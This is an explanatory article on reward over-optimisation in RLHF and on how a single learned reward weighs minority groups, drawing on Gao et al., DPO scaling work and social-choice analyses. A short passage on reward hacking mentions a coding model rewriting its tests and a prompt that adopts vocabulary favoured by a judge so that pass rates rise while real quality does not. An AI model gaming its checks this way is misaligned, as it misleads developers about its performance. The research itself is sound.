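# Reward over-optimisation and minority groups in pluralistic alignment

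## Learned rewards, policy optimisation and pluralistic alignment

A large language model first learns to predict text, then learns to answer requests in a way that people find useful. Much of this second stage, called post-training, relies on comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to give any answer a numerical score, called the reward. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

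Reward over-optimisation occurs when a model's reward score keeps rising while its answers get worse by the standard the score is meant to represent. Pluralistic alignment studies how to make a model serve people who want different things. Both subjects concern the score, which has to represent everyone who compared answers. A group that made few comparisons, or that wants something unusual, has little influence on what training rewards.

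### From a choice to a reward

Researchers treat the language model as a policy, π(y | x), which gives the probability of each answer y to a prompt x. RLHF starts from a policy that already answers tolerably well. To produce one for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI had about 40 contractors write example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The resulting model is the reference policy, π_ref, and researchers measure how far later training moves the model from it.

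The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, one for each pair. Any two contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, so in more than a quarter of cases they disagreed and the score could not match both.

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

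P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. To fit the reward, developers train a neural network that maps a prompt and an answer to a single number, choosing its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all comparisons, where y_w is the answer the annotator preferred and y_l is the other one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls this logistic regression on reward differences. It adds that the model is a local approximation to a complex feedback process, not a claim that human values really are a single number.

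This model's predictions depend only on the differences between rewards. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices, so the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. The fit is also the same for hesitation as for disagreement. When 60% of the choices go to one of two answers, the fitted difference is about 0.41 (the natural logarithm of 60/40), whether every annotator is unsure or 60% firmly prefer that answer and 40% firmly prefer the other.

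Researchers call the learned score the proxy reward because training maximises it in place of people's judgement. They judge the result by the gold reward, a score that represents what people actually want.

### Maximising the reward under a KL penalty

With a reward in hand, the developer looks for a policy whose answers score well but which stays close to the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective in this form:

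maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation averages over prompts and the answers that π produces. The KL divergence is the average, over those answers, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is measured in nats and is zero only when the two policies are identical. The KL coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises divergence from π_ref, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, and an unconstrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word) to limit over-optimisation.

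The objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy is the best one because, for any π, the objective on a given prompt equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_opt.

Optimisation reweights the answers that the reference policy already gives. An answer with no probability under the reference policy still has none afterwards, however high its reward. The odds of one answer against another change by a factor of exp((r₁ − r₂) / β), where r₁ and r₂ are their rewards and β is the weight of the KL penalty.

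Suppose a prompt asks whether a city should expand its car-free streets. The reference policy argues for and against expansion equally often, and 60% of the annotators' choices favour the argument for expansion. With β = 1, the tuned policy argues for expansion 60% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. With β = 0.1 and the same annotator choices, the odds become 60/40 raised to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the policy argues for expansion 98% of the time, at 0.61 nats.

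Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, conclude that, in general, strong optimisation can magnify aggregation errors that looked minor when the reward was only a set of scores. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger β in their paper means stronger optimisation.) Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that without the penalty, all the probability goes to the answer with the highest reward.

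In practice, training only approaches the exact solution. The policy is a neural network that uses the same parameters for every prompt, and algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjust those parameters step by step from sampled answers. The formula is still the best guide to the direction in which training moves the policy.

Best-of-n selection applies the same pressure without training the policy. It draws n answers from the reference policy, scores each with the reward, and returns the highest-scoring one. Increasing n, like decreasing β, strengthens this pressure. When tied scores are rare, the KL divergence from the reference policy is close to log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 nats for n = 16. Selection uses only the order of the scores. In the street example, best-of-4 selection therefore returns the argument against expansion only if all four draws make that argument, a chance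 of 1 in 16, whether the reward difference is 0.41 or 4.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which inverts the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the policy. DPO therefore fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### Learned rewards beside checkers and judges

In 2026, developers use preference rewards alongside other signals in post-training. For mathematics and code, a program can often check an answer against a known solution. *PaperGym* (2026), a paper on training models to write research plans, calls reinforcement learning from such verifiable rewards the dominant post-training paradigm for reasoning. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check, while preference reward models apply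 broadly but need preference data and can be opaque. Developers may also use different signals for different domains. The *DeepSeek-V4* technical report (2026) says that DeepSeek's engineers trained separate specialist models by reinforcement learning, each on the prompts and reward signals of its own domain, and then replaced the previous version's mixed reinforcement-learning stage with distillation.

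A language model can also judge responses to open-ended requests, often using a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria for the prompt. In Shan and Shao's formulation (*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, 2026), the judge scores each criterion and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. This makes the reward easier to inspect, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that it also makes the reward depend strongly on the quality of the judge.

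Rubric-based training can still rely on comparisons. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the model that writes the rubrics and the model that applies them on pairwise preference data, rewarding them for predicting the recorded choice, so it still matters whose choices were recorded. A question such as the one about car-free streets has no answer key, so disagreement between groups mostly affects the part of post-training that still depends on someone's preferences or a judge's.

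### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that standard methods fit a model to the average preference and treat variation between people as noise. They define three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive though inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects whichever perspective, value or group the user or developer specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a stated population does.

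Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply all three kinds of pluralism to the question of car-free streets. In their example, half of a population wants to expand them broadly, 30% want expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access. Overton pluralism requires an answer that covers all three positions. Steerable pluralism requires a model instructed to prioritise access for people with limited mobility to explain and follow that priority coherently. Distributional pluralism requires the model to take the three positions 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, respectively.

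The three forms serve small groups differently. Under the Overton form, whether a small group's view is included depends largely on how many supporters a view needs to count as reasonable. Steering can serve a group of any size if somebody has made its perspective available, though Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels reduce people to stereotypes. Under the distributional form, a view that 3% of people hold appears, by design, in 3% of answers, so a member of that group who asks once will most likely get somebody else's opinion.

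Maximising a single reward does not automatically produce any of the three kinds of pluralism. In the worked example, the policy matched the annotators' 60–40 split at β = 1, but only because the reference policy was evenly balanced, and it no longer matched at β = 0.1. Sorensen and colleagues report initial evidence, from their own experiments and other work, that standard alignment procedures reduce distributional pluralism in real models.

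A developer can instead build pluralism into the reward. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) reward a model for covering a larger share of reference perspectives and for keeping the perspectives in its answer distinct, with a small bonus for format. Their 3-billion-parameter model beat a 20-billion-parameter baseline by 37.4% in relative accuracy on a test of coverage. However, the score is still a proxy, because a sentence-similarity model decides whether the answer has covered a perspective. The reference perspectives come from a machine-generated dataset that people reviewed, and the model gets no reward for including a view missing from it.

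Any such claim also needs to specify the population it describes. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, where one group prefers option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two rates matches the overall rate of 50% exactly but misrepresents each group by 60 percentage points.

### Three meanings of "minority"

A group can be a minority because it makes up a small share of the model's users, supplied a small share of the annotations, or receives the lowest reward from the tuned model. A group can be a minority in one of these senses but not the others, as a hypothetical example shows, although people tend to assume that the three go together.

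A company builds a homework assistant whose users are 60% pupils, 30% parents and 10% teachers. The company wants expert judgement, so it recruits 70% of its annotators from among teachers, 25% from among pupils and 5% from among parents. Teachers and parents prefer answers that give hints, while pupils prefer the full solution. If annotators always choose the kind of answer their group prefers, three quarters of the comparisons favour hints, and under strong optimisation the assistant gives almost nothing else. Pupils are served worst, even though they are the majority of users. Teachers, the smallest group of users, are served very well. Parents are served equally well despite being the smallest group of annotators, because they happen to want what the teachers want.

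| Group | Share of users | Share of annotators | Preferred answer | Usual answer from the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 60% | 25% | Full solution | Hints |
| Parents | 30% | 5% | Hints | Hints |
| Teachers | 10% | 70% | Hints | Hints |

The gap between users and annotators exists in practice. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. Their data was more than 96% English. To test whether the reward carried over to new people, they trained reward models on data from four fifths of the labellers. These models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for labellers in the training set. The drop is small, but all the labellers had passed the same screening test, so the result gives little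 assurance about groups with different preferences.

A Bradley–Terry reward has no fixed zero, so a score of 2 on the pupils' scale is not equivalent to a score of 2 on the teachers' scale. To identify which group receives the lowest reward, researchers have to choose a common measure, such as how often each group's members prefer the tuned model's answer to the reference policy's. Here, "minority group" without further qualification means a group with a small share of the annotators.

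### Pooling gap and estimation error

A learned reward can fail a group for two separate reasons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling comparisons from many evaluators does not recover a neutral human preference. In addition, a reward model trained on a finite sample may not recover even the pooled preference.

The pooled reward is the single reward that all groups' comparisons together would determine with unlimited data. The pooling gap is the difference between the pooled reward and a group's own reward. This gap is large for the pupils, and collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same mix of annotators would not change it.

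Estimation error is the difference between a learned reward and the one that unlimited data would give. More comparisons tend to shrink it. The parents are the most exposed to it because the reward model has very little data on the kinds of request that mainly parents judge.

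## What reward over-optimisation is

A reward model's estimation errors matter little while the policy rarely gives the answers that the model misjudges. Optimisation makes these errors matter more because it moves the policy towards high-scoring answers, including some whose scores are high by mistake.

### The definition

Let R̂(π) be the average proxy reward of a policy's answers and R(π) their average gold reward. A step of optimisation from policy π₁ to policy π₂ is over-optimisation when:

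R̂(π₂) > R̂(π₁) and R(π₂) < R(π₁)

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares training, answer selection and prompt editing using this test. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines the term the same way. The test concerns the direction of change, so a policy can be well past its peak gold reward and still be better than the reference policy.

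If the proxy reward levels off, optimisation can't raise it further. If the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stays flat, the extra optimisation is wasted but does no damage. Not every error in a reward leads to over-optimisation. Wahi points out that a proxy that exceeds the gold reward by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers perfectly, so selecting by it is harmless.

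Usage varies, however. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes over-optimisation as a process in which quality first stops improving and eventually gets worse. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use a much broader definition that counts any error in the estimated reward as over-optimisation. That definition covers practically every learned reward, even before any optimisation. Their own experiment shows why the narrower definition is useful. Best-of-n selection with a weak reward model got worse at large n, but selection with a stronger, still imperfect one did not.

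Over-optimisation differs from deliberate gaming of a test, such as a coding model rewriting the tests it is supposed to pass, because it requires no intention to exploit anything. Even best-of-n selection, which involves no training, can over-optimise badly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for any behaviour that earns proxy reward in a way the developer would not endorse, and treats over-optimisation as one measurable form of it. An exploit need not make the gold reward fall. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt adopted vocabulary that an automated judge scored favourably. The pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while its precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

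### Why the winning answer is overrated

Suppose a model writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward model gives each one a proxy score equal to its true quality plus an error. If the errors average out to zero, the average score across all the answers is accurate, but the highest score tends to be too high. An answer can rank first because it is good, because the reward model overrates it, or for both reasons. Of two equally good answers, the more overrated one ranks higher, so choosing the highest-scoring answer tends to favour positive errors as well as quality.

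A small example shows the size of the effect. Let quality and error be independent, each following a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy score then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the winner's proxy score averages 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.50. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a formula for the part of such a score that is real. When both means are zero, it reads:

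expected quality at score s = s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the winner's 2.50 is, on average, 1.25 quality and 1.25 error. Choosing the best of the 16 answers by true quality would have gained 1.77. If the error had a variance of 4, only a fifth of the winner's apparent advantage would be real.

The exact solution for the KL-penalised policy shows the same split. In this example, it raises average quality and average error by 1/β each, at a KL divergence of 1/β² nats. The gold reward therefore rises with the square root of the KL divergence, and the proxy reward rises twice as fast.

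The developer gets lower quality than the score indicates, but this is not yet over-optimisation. In the formula, expected quality always rises with the score, so the gold reward keeps rising however large n becomes. Gao and colleagues likewise conclude that when they observe a fall, either the errors do not follow the distributions the formula assumes or some other mechanism is at work.

A single rare kind of answer is enough to make quality fall if the reward model badly misjudges it. Suppose one answer in a thousand is extremely long and has a quality of −2. The reward model gives this answer a score of 8, because longer answers were usually better in its training comparisons. The remaining answers are as before.

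| Draws (n) | Proxy, ordinary answers only | Gold, ordinary answers only | Proxy, with the rare answer | Gold, with the rare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.48 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.58 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.97 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 6.74 | −0.42 |

With 16 draws, the long answer turns up in fewer than 2% of cases and has little effect. With 1,000 draws, it turns up 63% of the time and is selected whenever it does. The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, while the gold reward rises to a peak and then falls below its starting value of zero. Every row uses the same reward model and differs only in the strength of selection.

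Gao and colleagues describe the two mechanisms in terms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Regressional Goodhart is selection on ordinary noise. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches answers unlike those in the training data, where the link between score and quality weakens. They expect that extremal Goodhart mainly caused the fall in gold reward in their experiments.

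### Measuring the fall with a gold model

Tracking true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of people. This gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair always marked as preferred. The team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labelled pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised policies against the proxies, using best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning with PPO, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

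In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the measurements. Roughly, α describes how steeply the curve rises at first, and β how strongly it bends down. This β is not the KL coefficient in the training objective.

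For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds for very small changes.

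The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran selections with n up to 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and no single prompt would have revealed the pattern, because individual prompts can behave quite differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the winning answer at n = 10 was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, the winner was a description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, an answer about potholes won, with a gold score of 0.55.

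Larger reward models gave higher gold rewards, and their gold reward curves bent down less. For best-of-n, both constants, α and β, changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, α barely changed, so the improvement appeared almost entirely in β. Training on more comparisons also helped, though α and β changed less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same data did not improve the gold reward, while training once on four times as much data improved it substantially.

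Policy size mattered less than the optimisation method. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. In their setting, adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

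The researchers acknowledge two limits of this design. First, their models were too weak to manipulate the reward on purpose, so the curves may not describe models that can. Second, the gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what annotators choose and what people really want.

### Where the square root comes from

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, explain the early part of these curves. They treat optimisation as the exact reweighting of the reference policy by the proxy reward r, with a strength t equal to 1 divided by the KL coefficient. When t is small, the average gold reward changes by about t · Cov(gold, r), where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two rewards tend to rise together. The KL divergence grows as t² · Var(r)/2.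 Expressing t in terms of the KL divergence gives:

gain ≈ A√KL + B · KL, where A = √2 · Cov(gold, r) / (standard deviation of r)

The first term dominates when the KL divergence is small, which explains the square root. B is the first correction, and a negative B means the gain is starting to level off. In the Gaussian example above, A is 1 and B is 0, so the curve never bends.

Choi and colleagues used people's ratings of summaries, translations and stories as the gold reward. They estimated A and B from one set of rated items and used them to predict the gain on others. Their forecasts had smaller errors than those from a formula using A alone, but were tested only up to 0.10 nats. In a small experiment with actual DPO training, scored by a reward model, the gain was about half what this idealised reweighting would yield at the same KL divergence. The formula using both A and B describes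 the start of optimisation and cannot predict an eventual collapse.

### Over-optimisation in direct alignment

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also leads to over-optimisation, even though it trains no separate reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO (squared loss) and SLiC (hinge loss). They tried seven values of the KL coefficient for each method. In place of a gold reward, they used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset.

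For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference policy. When the KL constraint was loose, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for the models' tendency to write increasingly long summaries did not remove the problem.

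Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about equally well, so the result is stronger evidence for a hump-shaped curve than for any exact formula. The strict definition of over-optimisation is also harder to apply to DPO, because there is no separate proxy reward to track. DPO has an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), but how accurately this predicted preferences had little relation to the quality of the model's summaries.

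Rafailov and colleagues trace the weakness to answers that nobody compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. One annotator prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and no one judges the third. The DPO loss is at its lowest whenever the first two answers have equal probability. The policy can therefore give each of them a probability of one half, or give them almost none and the third answer nearly all, although the data contain no evidence for or against the third. Disagreement between annotators is thus one way the comparisons can leave the policy underdetermined.

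### How much improvement the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean law for it. Aouad and colleagues set out to find one in September 2026. In their theoretical model, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A developer has M comparisons and may move the policy by at most K nats from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. The average gain in gold reward can then be no more than:

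σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the KL budget, it uses the standard inequality that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any t > 0. The first term reflects how far the policy has moved, and the second reflects how widely the rewards vary. Setting t to its best value, √(2K)/σ, gives a bound of σ√(2K). So a policy that changes little cannot concentrate much on the best answers, no matter how well the developer knows which answers those are.

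The amount of data limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The developer knows nothing about any other answer, so choosing one of those gives no gain on average. Of the compared answers, at most about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Even if the developer knew their rewards exactly, they could do no better than choose the best one, and the largest of that many normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on average. Both limits apply, so the average gain cannot exceed the smaller one.

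Because of the logarithm, additional data raises the limit surprisingly little. With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the data limit is 4.17, and increasing the KL budget beyond 8.7 nats does not raise it. With a hundredth of the data, the limit is still 2.87, and the useful KL budget drops to 4.1 nats. In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A developer with few comparisons from a small group should likewise expect a lower limit for that group.

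Aouad and colleagues also show that the bound is close to the best possible. A developer who chooses comparisons well can come within a constant factor of it, and this factor approaches √2 when data and budget are both large. However, the bound levels off as K grows rather than falling. It marks the point beyond which no information is left to guide optimisation, but it does not predict how much damage further optimisation will do.

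To test the law, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They evaluated the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. They recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n selection reached with each proxy at any n, and fitted a curve to these peaks.

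With error-free labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variance in the peaks (R²). For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies under best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The result also held when the team replaced best-of-n with exponential reweighting of the sampled answers. When random errors changed about a third of the labels, the variance explained fell to between 95% and 96%.

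The evidence clearly favours logarithmic growth over anything faster, but the square root is less certain. For the smallest proxies, the square-root fit was not significantly better than a line in log M, and the line did slightly better when the labels were noisy. The team increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. Finding the peak required the gold reward, which developers do not have in practice. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

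### One gold reward or several

Each of these experiments evaluates the policy with a single gold reward, either a large reward model, GPT-4's verdicts, or an average of human ratings. In the two gold-model studies, that reward also produced the training labels, so the pooling gap is zero by construction and every failure comes from the proxy not reproducing one consistent standard. These studies show a lot about estimation error, but they don't test what happens when the people who provide the labels want different things.

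A single gold reward also cannot show which users lose. If the average falls by 0.2, everyone could be slightly worse off, or a tenth of users could have lost 2 points and the rest nothing. The average can even rise while some users lose.

Several groups still share one proxy reward and one sequence of policies, but each group has its own gold reward and so its own curve. Choi and colleagues' formula applies to each group separately. A group's early gain depends on the covariance between its gold reward and the proxy over the reference policy's answers. If that covariance is negative, the group loses from the first step, as people who oppose more car-free streets do when the proxy favours expansion. For them, all optimisation is over-optimisation, even if the proxy describes the pooled preference perfectly.

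Less extreme differences also matter. Suppose 90% of users have a best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.2, while the other 10% have α = 0.4 and the same β. Suppose also that the two groups' rewards are on the same scale, which comparisons alone do not establish.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gain of the 90% | Gain of the 10% | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (peak for the 10%) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
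| 4.0 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 1.08 |
| 5.5 (peak of the average) | 1.25 | −0.16 | 1.10 |
| 6.25 (peak for the 90%) | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1.10 |

A developer who watches the average would stop at 5.5 nats and see no over-optimisation. By then the smaller group is 4.5 nats past its peak and worse off than under the reference policy. Between 1 and 6.25 nats, further optimisation helps the larger group and harms the smaller one, so the best place to stop depends on how much weight the developer gives to each.

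## What a single reward learns from groups that disagree

A developer who tunes one policy for several groups has to weigh them against one another. With a single reward, much of that weighing happens before optimisation starts, when the reward model learns from all the groups' comparisons at once. A group's influence on the result depends on its share of the comparisons, how strongly its members feel, and which answers the annotators compared. For now, we assume unlimited comparisons, which removes estimation error and isolates the pooling gap.

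### Averaging choices instead of utilities

Suppose several groups compare answers A and B. Group u supplies a share η(u) of the comparisons, and its members choose A with probability p_u. A comparison drawn at random then favours A with probability:

P = Σ η(u) · p_u

Let P be the average of the groups' probabilities of choosing A over B, weighted by their shares, and let d be the reward of A minus the reward of B. The average Bradley–Terry loss on this pair is −P log σ(d) − (1 − P) log(1 − σ(d)). Its slope in d is σ(d) − P, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = P. The pooled reward therefore reproduces the groups' weighted average. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) describe this in *MaxMin-RLHF* as implicit averaging over groups.

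A developer who wants to serve people well on average needs a different quantity, the average of their utilities (how much each person values each answer). The two averages can favour different answers. Suppose 80% of people prefer A by 0.5 and 20% prefer B by 3:

| | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of A minus utility of B | +0.5 | −3 | −0.2 |
| Chance of choosing A | 62.2% | 4.7% | 50.7% |

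B is better on average, because the 20% minority prefers B by 3, which contributes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, while the 80% majority prefers A by 0.5, which contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Yet A wins 50.7% of the comparisons, so its pooled reward is higher than B's by 0.03, the logarithm of 50.7/49.3. The pooling gap, which is the difference between a group's own preference and the pooled one, is 0.47 for the majority and 3.03 for the minority.

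Each member of the minority feels six times as strongly as a member of the majority, but the majority is only four times as large, so B has the higher total utility. In the comparisons, however, a preference appears only as a departure from 50%. The majority's choices are 12.2 percentage points from 50% and the minority's are 45.3 points from it, which is only 3.7 times as far. Because the majority is four times as large, B loses in the combined comparisons.

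The logistic curve causes this compression. Its slope is 0.25 where a person is indifferent and 0.045 where they prefer one option by 3, and the curve never rises above 100%. If the minority preferred B by more than 4.6, B would have the higher pooled reward, but its lead would never exceed 0.008. If the majority preferred A by 0.52 instead of 0.5, A would score higher however strongly the minority preferred B.

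In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) prove a more general version, assuming that utilities are linear in an answer's features and that the feature differences between compared answers are normally distributed. The pooled reward then points in the direction of a weighted average of people's utilities. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and about 0.048 for someone who picks the same answer 95% of the time. People with strong preferences therefore get less weight per unit of utility than people with weak ones.

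Whether this is a fault depends on what the utilities mean. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the only sign of a strong preference is that a person chooses consistently, and people can be perfectly consistent about something trivial. Treating one person's utility of 3 as six times another's 0.5 also assumes that their scales are comparable. Aouad and colleagues defend average utility with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) more cautiously argue that underweighting strong preferences hurts a minority with a great deal at stake, but that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. The pooling gap exists on either view, because the pooled reward represents people in the minority as almost indifferent when they are not.

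### What comparisons cannot reveal

A better method of fitting the reward would not solve the problem. In a second population where everybody prefers A by 0.03, people would also choose A 50.7% of the time. With one comparison per person, the data would look identical to those from the 80/20 population. A is better on average in the second population and B is better on average in the 80/20 one, but no algorithm can distinguish the two populations from these data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons are not enough to rank answers by average utility. According to Halpern and colleagues, the problem remains for every non-linear relation between reward differences and choice probabilities.

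A developer can get around this problem by collecting more information or by making more assumptions. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. How long a person takes to choose may also indicate how strong their preference is.

Aouad and colleagues take the second route and assume that individual utilities are spread symmetrically around their average. Under that assumption, the answer that wins most comparisons also has the higher average utility. Their method replaces the usual loss with one that counts only how often the reward picks the winner. They tested it on simulated people calibrated to real users, without imposing symmetry. The learned reward ranked 8% of pairs differently from the population's average preference, against 12% for standard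 training. But the 80/20 population is far from symmetric, and this method would also choose A there.

### Pooling as a Borda count

With three or more answers, a single reward usually can't match the average choice probability of every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what it matches instead. They write of "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They assume unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn answers and a reward that can score each answer independently. The pooled reward then ranks answers by their Borda count:

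r(a) > r(b) exactly when BC(a) > BC(b), where BC(a) is the average probability that a beats another answer

The name comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in the 18th century. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each answer's reward is zero, so the answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher reward.

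This ranking can contradict a direct vote. Suppose annotators compare three answers to the question about car-free streets. A argues for expansion, B argues against it, and C is a clumsy paraphrase of B. 60% of the annotators rank them A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always chooses according to their own ranking.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
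|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The pooled reward ranks B first, about 0.3 above A. That gap implies that 58% of annotators would choose B over A, but only 40% do. Without C, A would rank first. Including C, a bad paraphrase, makes the pooled reward favour the smaller group, so a single reward is not the same as majority rule.

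Halpern and colleagues expect such near-duplicates to be common because a language model often words the same answer in many ways. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions, though the developer must first decide how to measure similarity. They also note that the Borda count tends to rank answers that most people find acceptable above answers that split opinion.

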